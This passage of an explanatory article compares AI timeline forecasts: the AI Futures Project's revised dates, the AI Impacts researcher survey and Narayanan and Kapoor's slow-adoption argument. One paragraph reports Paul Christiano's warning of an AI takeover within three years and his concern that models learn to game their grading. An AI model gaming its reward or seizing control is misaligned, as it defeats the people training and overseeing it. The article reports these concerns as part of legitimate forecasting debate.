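METR's assessment persuaded the AI Futures Project to move its dates forward. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather keep its AI researchers than employ the world's best human team working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able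 to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Their methods give dates for the AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods use the same METR estimate or figures that Anthropic reported about itself. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implies. The February date comes from keeping only the runs of that model that match the new estimate. But such an unlikely result may mean the model is wrong, in which case those few runs deserve less trust too. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. They deserve credit for publishing the miss and for choosing dates close enough to check.

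Surveys cover many more people but depend heavily on wording. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. On a separate question about every occupation, rather than every task, the 50 per cent date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a gap of 69 years makes little sense. Both questions were about what would be possible, not about adoption. The survey is also three years old, and the 50 per cent date for tasks had moved 13 years earlier since the previous year's survey.

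Some leading researchers now talk about timescales of a few years. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. For Christiano's warning to come true, very capable systems would have to exist within three years, but most employers would not have to be using them.

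The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a technology transforms society only as fast as people and institutions adapt to it. Electric motors took decades to raise factory output substantially because owners first had to redesign their factories around them. Hospitals and courts have good reasons to adapt even more slowly. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

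Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong on wide use but weaker against the prospect that a few companies will soon have extremely capable systems. An AI developer can start using its own new model the same day, without asking a regulator, which may be why AI research is changing faster than medicine. The developer still needs models that can handle messy work, though, and OpenAI's internal figures are one way to track progress on that. If the tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time now take a person about 12 minutes, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a full working day around May 2028. If it were still under an hour by then, that would be strong evidence against the short forecasts.
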